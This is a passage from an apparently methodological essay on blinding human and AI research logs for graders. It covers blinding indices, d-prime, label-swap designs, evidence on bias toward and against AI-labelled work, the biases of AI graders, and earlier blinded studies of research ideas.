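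The AI reviewers named much the same clues but applied them consistently. They also took exact parameter ranges, and testing on simulations before using real data, as signs of a human author. Although both are good practice in a research plan, these reviewers scored the human plans about a point lower than the AI plans. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where the two main AI reviewers gave the AI plans 4.9 or 5.0 on average and the human plans 3.75. For methods and feasibility it was only about 0.6 to 0.75 points. Sonnet 4.6, which failed to identify a third of the AI plans, also favored AI plans much less overall, by half a point.

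Jia Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias because the human reviewers showed no such preference. They are probably right, although nobody carried out the projects to see which plans worked.

The human reviewers' overall result was a near tie, but results differed greatly between projects. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak (one scored only 2.4). The team reports a correlation of −0.95 between the AI plans' lead and the human plan's score. The correlation is so strong partly because the lead is calculated by subtracting the human score. If the AI plans had scored the same on every project, it would have been exactly −1. Still, it shows how much a comparison with one human per task depends on that person's effort.

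### Measuring how far the guesses beat chance

Clinical trials have the same problem, because patients may guess whether they received the drug or the placebo. In 2004 the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a blinding index that treats each arm separately. For either arm it is

$$B = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

The index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. For the physics plans and the human reviewers, it is

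$$B_{\text{AI}} = 0.79 - 0.21 = 0.58 \qquad B_{\text{human}} = 0.72 - 0.28 = 0.44$$

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives two rule-of-thumb limits for successful blinding, a strict 0.2 and a looser 0.3. Both arms of the physics study are well above both limits. The figure for human plans is very uncertain, though, because it comes from 32 guesses about eight plans. Even if all 32 guesses were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.13 to 0.75.

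Blinding can work much better than this. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also computed the index for a 2023 trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by an AI or by sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans. The index was only 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers, partly because 43% of the answers were "don't know". But even when the cardiologists did guess, they were right only 57% of the time, presumably because reading a scan leaves less room for personal habits than writing a page of planning.

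The index for one arm can mislead when guessers lean towards one answer. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment. The index for the real acupuncture arm is 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding failed completely, even though hardly anyone could tell the treatments apart. Reviewers who expect most logs to come from AI would produce the same pattern.

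A simpler index, from 2024, avoids this. It is the share of AI plans that reviewers called AI minus the share of human plans that they called AI, which is 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51 for the physics study. A reviewer who calls everything AI gets 0. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues consider the index suitable for any ratio of arm sizes, whereas Bang's index works best when the arms are equal in size. The simpler index cannot include "don't know" answers, so a study that uses it should require reviewers to choose either AI or human.

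Psychologists measure the same ability with d′ (d-prime). It assumes that each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how AI-like it is, and that the reviewer says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the average impressions of AI and human plans, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(0.79) - z(0.28) = 0.81 + 0.58 \approx 1.4$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reader who can't tell the two apart has a d′ of 0. With a d′ of 1.4, a reviewer who received one AI plan and one human plan would pick out the AI plan about 84% of the time.

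Single guesses were much less reliable than that, especially guesses of "human". The four reviewers made 32 guesses about human plans and 96 about AI plans. They guessed "human" 23 times for the human plans and 20 times for the AI plans, so a guess of "human" was right only 53% of the time, while a guess of "AI" was right 89% of the time. If half of the plans had been human and the reviewers equally skilled, a guess of "human" would have been right about 77% of the time. This matters when comparing grades by what the reviewer believed, because nearly half of these reviewers' "human" guesses were about AI plans.

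### Guessing authorship from quality

A blinding index can be high even if the editing worked. A reviewer who thinks agents do poor research will guess "AI" for poor logs. If the agents' logs really are worse, that reviewer will beat chance without any clues in the wording or layout.

Suppose the editing in the invented study of 48 logs is perfect, but the AI logs are worse by 0.64 points, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect. Within one arm and task, a reviewer's impressions of the logs have a standard deviation of about 1.08 points, which combines the standard deviations of real quality (0.6) and the reviewer's own noise (0.9). A reviewer who labels the worse half of the logs as AI will be right 62% of the time, and the index will be 0.23 in both arms. That is over the strict limit, even though quality is the reviewer's only clue.

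In the physics study, the human reviewers gave both groups of plans the same average score, so overall quality can't explain much of their guessing. But they guessed before they scored. A reviewer who has just written "AI" may score the plan more harshly, or more generously to be fair, and either could have changed the averages. Jia Liu and colleagues tested the other order only on an AI reviewer, Codex 5.5 Pro. It scored every plan before guessing, and it still identified the source of all 32 and scored the AI plans a point higher. The order probably made little difference to that model, but it might have affected the four physicists.

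### When and how to ask for the guess

Reviewers should grade each log before guessing whether it came from an AI, and they shouldn't be able to change the grade afterwards. But a reviewer with 12 logs to read will have the question in mind from the second log onwards. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies of how well people recognise AI content, includes a small experiment on conversations. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those without warning. Reviewers of logs will know from the start that some are by AI, but a reminder after every log could still make them search for clues instead of grading.

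It's therefore safer to collect all the guesses after reviewers have graded the last log, and to let them look back at the logs as they guess. At four hours per log, they will have done about 44 hours of reading since the first one. A study with enough reviewers could ask a random half to guess after every log and the rest only at the end, then compare the two groups' grades to see whether being asked changes them.

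Reviewers should rate their confidence as well as judge whether a log came from AI. In the manual therapy trial reported in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, patients answered yes or no to whether their treatment was real and rated their certainty from 0 to 100. They did this after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions, so the analysts could follow how beliefs changed. A scale like this keeps more information than a "don't know" box and lets analysts separate reviewers who were sure from those who guessed.

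Reviewers should also give a reason and point to a line in the log. If they mostly cite tidy wording, the organisers need to improve the editing. If they mostly cite runs that nobody repeated, the clue is in the researcher's conduct, which the editor has to leave alone. Somebody should then check whether each clue is really more common in one arm, because reviewers can be confidently wrong, as with LiteBIRD.

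To separate quality from other clues, the analysts can compare guesses about human and AI logs that other reviewers gave the same grade. If the guesses are still more accurate than chance among these logs, quality probably doesn't fully explain the reviewers' accuracy. The test is imperfect because grades are noisy and two logs with the same grade may be good in different ways.

A few more readers who guess which logs come from AI but don't grade them would be useful before the main study. They can search freely for clues without affecting any grades, and the organisers can correct the editing before grading starts. Editors could have caught the phrase "this internship" this way.

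Even if reviewers in the invented study guessed at random, the 95% interval for each arm's index, based on 72 readings, would be about ±0.23, so the study couldn't show that either arm was under the strict limit of 0.2. The interval for the simple index, which uses both arms, would be about ±0.16. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if guesses were independent even though three people read the same log.

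### Who can recognise AI text

In Ramos's review, 17 of the 30 studies concluded that people were not reliably better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. The longest documents were manuscripts of about 2,500 words on mouth and jaw surgery. Twenty experienced surgeons identified the authors correctly only 54% of the time, which suggests that knowing the subject doesn't help much on its own.

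Experience with AI writing helps people recognize it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and a similar length. On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance at telling which were AI-written, although they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. Five people who often used the models for writing were right over 90% of the time, without training or feedback.

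The table puts these readers on the same scale as the physicists and the cardiologists.

| Readers | Material | AI items identified | Human items called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who did not write with AI | Nonfiction articles | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Cardiologists who made a guess | Interpretations of scans | 57% | 42% | 0.4 |
| Four physicists | One-page research plans | 79% | 28% | 1.4 |
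| Five people who often wrote with AI | Nonfiction articles | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

Over all five rounds, the majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Paraphrasing the AI articles made no difference. For the last round, Russell and colleagues bought lists of clues from them and told the model to avoid everything on the lists, but the majority verdict was still right about all 60 articles.

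Individual readers could fail badly, though. One took informal language as a sign of a human author. When OpenAI's o1-pro began to write informally, this reader identified only 17% of its articles, and none of those written to avoid the clues that readers look for. Another reader relied on words ChatGPT often uses and did worse on articles by Claude.

People who grade machine-learning research logs in 2026 are probably much closer to the frequent users than to the surgeons, since most of them work with language models every day. Organisers should expect them to guess well. But Russell and colleagues disguised only the AI articles, while in a log study the same model would rewrite the logs from both arms. Vocabulary was their readers' most common clue, appearing in 53% of explanations. If typical AI words appear in every log, graders can't use that clue and have to rely on the ideas and decisions.

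### Testing the edited logs with software

A classifier can check whether writing style reveals which logs come from AI, without using up any reviewers. The organisers give it only features that have little to do with the research, such as sentence length, punctuation and common function words, and test whether it can tell human logs from AI logs on tasks it wasn't trained on. If it can, the editor still has stylistic differences to remove. If reviewers guess well even though the classifier fails, they are probably relying on how the research was done or how good it was.

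The closest evidence on work records comes from code commits, which are saved changes to a program, each with a short message. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits and removed the signatures that coding agents leave. They measured how often a detector rated an agent's commit as more likely to be AI-written than a human's, where chance would be 50%. The best detectors did so 86% of the time, which is about what the physicists' d′ would give. Detectors did just as well with the message alone, but scored 72% with the code alone.

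Most of the difference was length. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages had 73 words and the human ones had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the main detector's score fell from 79% to 54% for Claude Code, close to chance, and from 82% to 69% for GitHub's Copilot. This strongly supports putting the same length limits on both arms. A detector that kept Copilot's "Initial plan" lines and co-author credits reached 91% on the size-matched commits, which supports removing boilerplate as well. The human commits may include some unsigned AI work, so the true differences could be larger.

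*AgenTag* (2026) reports a similar result for telling one agent from another. Descriptions and commit messages were nearly as useful as all the data together, and the code added little. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, told five agents apart almost perfectly using 41 features, some of them from the code.

Rewriting a text may hide which model wrote it without hiding that a model wrote it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026), a classifier named the right model for 98.7% of passages on financial risk, but for only 29% after another model had rewritten them in the style of company filings. A second classifier still separated the rewritten passages from human ones almost perfectly. It may have learned to recognise summaries, because the AI passages were summaries and the human ones were extracts from real filings. Armstrong also left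 the human passages as they were. A log study that gives humans and AIs the same tasks and rewrites both sets of logs would avoid these problems.

The latest general-purpose models are harder to fool than these classifiers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who had its ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time when a person had supplied them and a model had written or edited the prose, and to AI 89% of the time when a model had done both. When a model rewrites every log, reviewers likewise have to judge who had the ideas behind AI prose. Accuracy on human ideas would probably be lower than 99% after a full rewrite, because that figure includes human texts with very light AI edits. Even so, organisers shouldn't assume that a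 rewrite will hide a log's origin from a current model.

Blinding probably can't work for AI graders, but it may work for human reviewers as long as they don't paste the logs into a chatbot. The rules for reviewers should forbid this.

The same models can also threaten the privacy of the human participants. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. Rewriting the text with AI gave only partial protection. Researchers who join a human arm should know that someone might identify them from their log and connect them to any bad decisions in it.

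### Whether long logs give more away

A log that covers several days contains far more text than a one-page plan, so reviewers can combine many small clues. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that an ideal detector can always succeed with enough text, unless human and AI writing follow exactly the same distribution. In practice, *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) found that its detector did much worse on texts under 500 characters and wrongly flagged many human-written ones as AI.

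Suppose a single decision record separates the arms with a d′ of only 0.2, so that a reader comparing an AI record with a human one would pick correctly 56% of the time. For a reader who weighs $n$ records perfectly, the separation grows to

$$d'_n = d'_1 \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between records in the same log. With 50 independent records, d′ is 1.4, as high as for the physicists. But records in one log share the habits of one researcher. If $c$ is 0.1, d′ reaches only 0.6, and even an endless log wouldn't get it much higher.

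Nobody has measured $c$ or the starting value for research logs, and reviewers won't weigh 50 records perfectly. The surgeons had 2,500 words and still did barely better than chance. Reviewers who know what to look for may gain more from longer logs, especially for clues that only show up over time. For example, one unrepeated run means little, but many readers might conclude that a log came from an agent if it shows no repeated runs in 50 experiments.

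Reviewers may also get better at recognizing AI logs as they read more of them. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game where they had to find the AI among the players. Their odds of voting correctly were about 1.5 times as high on the second day as on the first, apparently because they remembered how the AI behaved. A reviewer who reads six logs by the same agent could similarly learn its habits. Using several agents would make this harder, and comparing the accuracy of early and late guesses would show whether it happened.

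Organisers could easily test how log length affects people's accuracy in spotting AI logs, using readers who don't grade. One group would see the first five decision records of each log, a second group the first 20, and a third the whole log. If accuracy rises steeply with length, grading short excerpts would protect the blinding better, but reviewers would see much less of how a researcher decides when to change course or stop.

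## Separating bias about AI from real differences in quality

Reviewers can recognise every AI log and still grade fairly, as long as recognising a log doesn't change its grade. The label effect is how much that recognition changes the grade. Ordinary blinded grades can't reveal it, because AI logs might get low grades for being worse, for seeming to come from an agent, or for both. Organisers have to change the label while keeping the log the same to separate these two causes.

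### Showing the same log under different labels

In a label-swap experiment, organisers show each log with a human label, an AI label or no label, chosen at random, so about half of the labels are false. Each reviewer sees only one version of a log, because anyone who saw the same log twice would guess the experiment's purpose. Suppose the average grades on the scale from 1 to 6 are as follows.

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
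|---|---|---|---|
| Human logs | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| AI logs | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

For the labelled logs, the earlier model of a grade gains two terms:

$$y = \mu + \Delta x + \beta b + \gamma x b + \text{task} + \text{reviewer} + \text{log} + \text{error}$$

As before, $x$ marks the source of the log. The variable $b$ marks its label in the same way, with ½ for AI and −½ for human. The source term $\Delta$ is the gap in grades between AI and human logs with the same label, and the label term $\beta$ is the change in grade when a log's label changes from human to AI. The interaction $\gamma$ is the extra change in grade from an AI label when the log really is by AI.

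Averaged over the two labels, the AI logs in the table score 2.85 and the human logs 3.35, so $\Delta$ is −0.5. The AI label lowers the scores of human logs by 0.3 points and those of AI logs by 0.5, so $\beta$ is −0.4 and $\gamma$ is −0.2. A negative $\gamma$ could arise if the AI label makes reviewers search harder for faults and the AI logs have more of them.

With truthful labels, the gap is 2.6 − 3.5 = −0.9, which equals $\Delta + \beta$. An unblinded study would report this gap, although the labels cause nearly half of it. With every label reversed, the gap is −0.1, which equals $\Delta - \beta$. The two gaps differ by twice the label effect, so a study that compares true labels with reversed ones gets a figure twice as large as the bias in ordinary open grading.

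The unlabelled logs can show whether reviewers mark AI work down or human work up, but only if the reviewers can't guess whether a human or an AI wrote each log. In the table, they evidently can guess, because the unlabelled gap is −0.7 instead of −0.5.

A false label also has to be believable. Some reviewers won't accept that a person wrote a log full of an agent's habits, so the organisers should ask each reviewer at the end who they thought wrote it. Suppose the AI label raises the share of reviewers who believe an AI wrote the log from 30% to 80%, and lowers the average grade by 0.2 points. If the label affects grades only through that belief, believing an AI wrote the log lowers the grade by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 points.

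### How much bias gets past the blinding

Let $p_A$ be the share of AI logs that reviewers believe to be AI, and $p_H$ the share of human logs that they believe to be AI. If the belief has the same effect on both kinds of log, the bias in the blinded gap is

$$\text{bias} = \beta\,(p_A - p_H)$$

The four physicists who reviewed research plans thought 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human plans were written by AI. If thinking a plan is by AI lowers its score by 0.4 points (an illustrative value), the average score falls by 0.79 × 0.4, or 0.32 points, for the AI plans and by 0.11 for the human plans. About 0.2 points of the measured gap is then bias, which is why the unlabelled gap in the table is −0.7 when the real gap is −0.5.

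The difference $p_A - p_H$ is the simple blinding index, which was 0.51 in the physics study, so organisers who have collected guesses already have one of the two quantities needed for the correction. At an index of 0.2, the same label effect would add only 0.08 points of bias. If reviewers favour AI work, the bias has the opposite sign and the blinded gap makes the agents' work look better than it is.

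The correction matters most when the gap is small. The physicists gave AI and human plans almost identical average scores. If they docked 0.4 points from plans they suspected were written by AI, the AI plans were really about 0.2 points better. Nobody measured whether suspected authorship affected the physicists' scores, so a tie is still the natural reading, but the data can't rule out a modest lead for either side.

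The difference in grades between logs that reviewers took for AI and logs they took for human is not a sound estimate of $\beta$, because the grade can influence the guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, whatever the real source, and it warns that ratings and guesses will be linked whichever comes first. In the invented study of 48 logs, a reviewer with no label effect who guessed that the worse half were AI would give those logs about 1.7 points less than the others. An analyst who treated this difference as bias would correct the results by far too much.

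Estimating $\beta$ properly requires assigning labels to the logs. If reviewers read each of 36 logs four times, twice under each label, the 144 readings would give $\beta$ a standard error of about 0.15. That is just precise enough to detect an effect of 0.4, and the readings would take as many hours as the main study. Correcting for the label effect would raise the standard error of the gap only from 0.23 to about 0.24. Organisers could save money by labelling short excerpts instead, but they would have to assume that the label matters as much for an excerpt as for a whole log.

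### How people react to AI labels

Early evidence suggested that people reward human work more than they punish AI work. Zhang and Gosline (2023) had people evaluate advertising and campaign copy. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred the AI's copy when they didn't know the source. When they were told, their opinion of copy with human involvement rose, and their opinion of the AI's copy stayed the same. Zhang and Gosline called this human favoritism. In a comparison of human and AI work, raising the human scores biases the result as much as lowering the AI scores by the same amount.

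Nobody appears to have published a label-swap experiment on research logs. Even for ordinary papers, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) write in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that they know of no study testing whether a statement about AI use changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest technical experiments are about code.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Gai et al., 2025) had 1,026 engineers evaluate the same Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill et al., 2026) puts that penalty at 0.31 standard deviations overall, with 0.46 among engineers who hadn't adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among those who had.

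Butler and colleagues then ran their own test at Microsoft, where 98% of the participants used AI to generate code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excluded a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found. Ratings of the code didn't detectably change either. But the engineers gave the same code lower marks for quality, readability and security when its author was labeled as junior. A log study should therefore hide whether a human participant is a student or a professor as carefully as it hides which participants are AI.

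Some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues examined 238 comments on code with the label, of which 28 mentioned AI, and 236 comments on code without it, of which 7 did. This shows that some engineers noticed the label, but Butler and colleagues didn't ask all of them whether they had. If only half noticed it, the effect on those who did would be about twice the measured effect, though still small.

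If grades have a standard deviation of 1.08 points, as in the invented study, 0.31 standard deviations is about a third of a point and 0.07 is less than a tenth. If reviewers guessed as well as the physicists did, the bias in the gap would be about 0.17 points in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The illustrative 0.4 is thus probably high for reviewers who use AI every day. But these ratings were of the author's competence, and both labels described a person who had used AI as a tool, whereas reviewers in a log study may suspect that no person did the research.

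The results for scientific writing are mixed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed machine-learning abstracts to 69 readers with some training in the field. Some readers were told whether each abstract was written by a person, written by an AI, or written by a person and edited by an AI. The rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human abstracts was 0.38 among readers who guessed and 0.78 among those who were told. Average trust in AI-written abstracts was about the same in both groups (0.51 and 0.54). This pattern resembles favoritism toward human writing, but the difference was largest for AI-edited abstracts (0.28 and 0.83). The groups were small, and no abstracts were falsely labeled.

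In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Lee and colleagues had expert reviewers judge abstracts double-blind after human authors had edited them. The reviewers accepted abstracts at similar rates whether the first draft came from a person or an AI. Hazra and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses, in which evaluators favored texts labeled as human-written, even when the label was false. Both findings can hold, since reviewers who rate two sets of texts similarly when blinded might still favor one set if they saw labels.

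### The full swap, on literary style

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the complete design, though on literature. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Readers chose which of the two versions better matched the style. One group saw no authorship labels, one saw true labels, and one saw the labels reversed. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

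| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin report the difference between the last two columns as the bias, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the models. As with the invented grades, this counts the label effect twice. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered people's preference for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 points. This still turned a modest preference for them into a slight preference for Queneau's.

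The human label also named Queneau, so readers may have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" only on AI models, which showed a similar bias. Reviewers of research logs have more evidence to judge by than readers judging a sonnet, so labels could well affect them less.

### Human and AI games sold in one market

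In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people would pay more for human work. Participants designed small computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and could play the game between rounds. For the AI's games, another model wrote a single instruction to the same coding agent and never tested the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. The three studies had 1,025 participants, including 180 people from creative professions who only designed games.

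Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and buyers who did know would pay 6.0 cents more. The comparison isolates the effect of the label because the blinding worked almost perfectly. Buyers in the blind group of the last study put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59.3% on average for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Those who were told the source remembered it correctly for 93% of games, so inattention can't explain why the two premiums were so similar.

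The estimated label effect is −0.8 cents (p = 0.79), which implies a 95% interval of very roughly −7 to +5 cents. The data are therefore consistent with a label effect about as large as the AI's whole lead. This result is good evidence against a strong preference for human games, but weaker evidence than it first seems that there is no preference at all.

Conlon and Schwardmann say it is unclear how far their results extend to scientific research, which is very different from judging games. A player learns within a minute whether a game is fun, and the player's own enjoyment is the only standard, so knowing who designed it adds nothing. A reviewer who has read a log for four hours may still not know whether its conclusion is true, so the reviewer's opinion of agents could affect the grade much more. The buyers in the study also weren't experts, and nobody's profession depended on the verdict.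 The study is more useful as a model for study design, because it combines a blind arm, a disclosed arm, a test of guessing and a test of whether people noticed the label.

### Why the findings conflict

Familiarity with AI explains part of the conflict. The adopters studied by Gai and colleagues and the Microsoft engineers showed almost no penalty. But Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The effect was smaller but still present among evaluators who viewed technology favourably.

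The AI's share of the work may also matter. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, software engineers rejected more patches when they were labeled as written by a machine alone. Schilke and Reimann found that people trust an autonomous AI more than a person who admits to using one. The label in a log study is "an AI did this alone", so these two results suggest opposite effects for it.

Studies of fiction are no more consistent. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label, and found no average penalty for the AI label. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found a penalty that persisted through several attempts to reduce it. Todasco's readers thought the stories with a human label had taken far longer to write, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. Graders might likewise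 give a research log more credit if they believe a person spent a week on it than if they believe an agent spent a weekend.

The penalty may also depend on how good the work is. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences and used word frequencies to detect AI text. Among papers that another reviewer had rated poorly, human reviewers gave those with AI text about a point less than the others. Among highly rated papers, the scores did not differ. Reviewers may forgive AI text when the research is good, or the poorly rated papers with AI text may have been weaker than the other poorly rated papers. One other reviewer's rating is too noisy to rule out the second explanation. If the first is right, a single $\beta$ for all logs would undercorrect the poor ones and overcorrect the good ones.

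Organisers can't use any of these studies to estimate with much confidence how an AI label would affect their reviewers' grades. A small penalty seems more likely than a large one for reviewers who use agents every day and grade by specific criteria, but this is a guess based on similar cases.

### Whether authorship is fair evidence

Some people would object to calling all of this bias. A reviewer who knows that an AI did the work can infer something about faults that the log doesn't show. Suppose 30% of AI logs and 10% of human logs contain a serious error that no reviewer could find in the time available, and such an error should lower the score by 2 points. A reasonable reviewer would then expect an AI log to deserve 0.4 points (0.2 × 2) less than a human log that reads equally well. That difference equals the label effect in the example, but it involves no prejudice.

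Knowing who or what wrote a piece of work can also make reviewers more careful. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment on code review. Developers who knew that a language model had written the code inspected and repaired it differently, and did some kinds of checking more thoroughly and with better results. Blinding removes this extra care, or at least keeps reviewers from directing it to where they expect errors.

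Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer who has doubts should check the evidence, code and data, and that lowering a rating for the disclosure alone is a bias. They compare it to marking down a paper because a master's student collected the data. Their standard seems too strict for a reader who can't check anything. Such a reader has to rely on averages, and ignoring a real difference in error rates would make their judgments worse.

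A better reply is that reviewers who apply the discount are assuming part of what the study is meant to measure. A laboratory deciding whether to act on an agent's conclusion should use everything it knows, including how often agents are wrong, but a blinded comparison is supposed to find that out from the logs. If reviewers subtract 0.4 points because they already believe agents make more hidden errors, that belief will appear in the results as a finding, even if the newest agents have stopped making those errors. The discount also applies equally to every AI log, so a careful log loses points for errors in other logs, and any error a reviewer does find is counted twice. The unblinded graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could have applied such a discount without any ill will.

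One study can answer both questions. Reviewers grade each blinded log and lock the grade. The organisers then reveal who did the work and ask how much the reviewers would rely on the conclusion without repeating the experiments. Separate checkers look for hidden errors in the human and AI logs with equal effort. Lower reliance on the AI logs is partly justified if the checkers find more errors in them. Otherwise, it came from prejudice or outdated experience.

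### AI graders

AI graders are cheap enough to read every log many times, but they have their own biases, which can favor either AI or human work. The main AI reviewers in the physics study favored AI plans by about a point. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers in 66% of comparisons on the same topic and human papers in 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones.

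Such figures mix preference with quality, and the preference often shrinks when researchers separate the two. Sharma and colleagues first found that reviewers who had used AI gave higher scores in general, and a further 0.38 points to papers with AI text. When they compared reviews of the same paper, this further increase fell to 0.10 points, which was not quite significant, and among accepted papers they found no clear sign of it. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers with AI text were more often weak.

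Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then grade one another's selections. Several models seemed to favour their own selections. The self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This suggests that much of the apparent bias towards AI work is a preference for familiar prose, which is another reason to have one model rewrite the logs from both arms.

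Telling a model judge that a selection was its own, rather than another model's, still raised the scores it gave by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. The interaction between the label and actual authorship was close to zero, so the label had about the same effect whether or not it was true.

Labels that contrast AI with human work usually make graders judge the AI work less favourably. In the literary test, labels affected the 13 models more than twice as strongly as they affected people. Leysen and colleagues took 150 real conference submissions and changed only the statement about AI use. None of the six AI reviewers significantly penalised AI help with writing, nor did any of those tested on help with code or research penalise that. Three gave lower ratings when the statement described an agent that had planned and run the experiments, and all six did when it described an AI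 that had done everything. The penalty for work done entirely by AI ranged from 0.2 to 4.1 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review first.

An AI grader may reward AI prose that it recognises but mark the same text down when it carries an AI label. It isn't clear why, but recognition alone doesn't seem to trigger the penalty, because the AI reviewers in the physics study mostly recognised the AI plans and still favoured them. Organisers should never tell an AI grader who did the work, and they should run a label swap on the exact model and instructions they plan to use. Leysen and colleagues paid about 6 cents per review on average, so the swap costs very little compared with the same test on people.

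### Mixed human and AI panels

A mixed panel averages the biases of its members. If three human graders have no bias and one AI grader favors AI logs by a point, the panel's average score for AI logs rises by 0.25 points relative to human logs. Adding more AI graders would reduce noise but increase the bias, because they tend to share it. Using models from different companies may not help. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, both the Claude and the ChatGPT reviewers gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans. Human graders' bias against AI could cancel out AI graders' bias toward it, but only by chance.

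*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that language models rate papers higher than people do. This leniency doesn't change the gap between human and AI logs if the grader adds the same amount to every score. Using too little of the scale is a bigger problem, because it would shrink any gap towards zero and make the weaker arm look better than it is. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three newer models on 300 conference submissions and found that they too used a narrower part of the scale than people. Their reviews also criticized missing comparisons with baselines more often than people's reviews did, and computing costs less often.

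Because of these differences, the main estimate of $\Delta$ should come from human grades, with the AI grades reported beside it. If both kinds of grader read all the logs, the analysts can subtract the human graders' gap from the AI graders' gap. A difference near zero would support using AI graders to extend the study to logs that no human has time to read. A large difference wouldn't show which kind of grader is biased, and the analysts would need to test both by swapping the labels on the logs.

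## What blinded comparisons of human and AI research work have found

Studies that hid authorship from graders cover most stages of research, from ideas to finished papers. AI work has generally done best when graders judged a proposal or review as written, and less well when someone had to carry out the work. The studies used models of very different ages, though, so some of this pattern may reflect progress in AI.

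### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the best-known blinded comparison of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Their method is still worth copying, though the model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary of the study, Si and colleagues paid 49 machine-learning specialists $300 each to write one proposal with a problem statement, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the team checked by hand that the human ones kept their content. In a small trial, expert judges who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

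Seventy-nine specialists, 24 of whom had also written proposals, scored the proposals from 1 to 10. Human and AI proposals scored about the same on feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. The AI proposals scored higher on novelty, at 5.62 against 4.86. The AI proposals that one of the researchers picked by hand as the best scored 5.78 on novelty.

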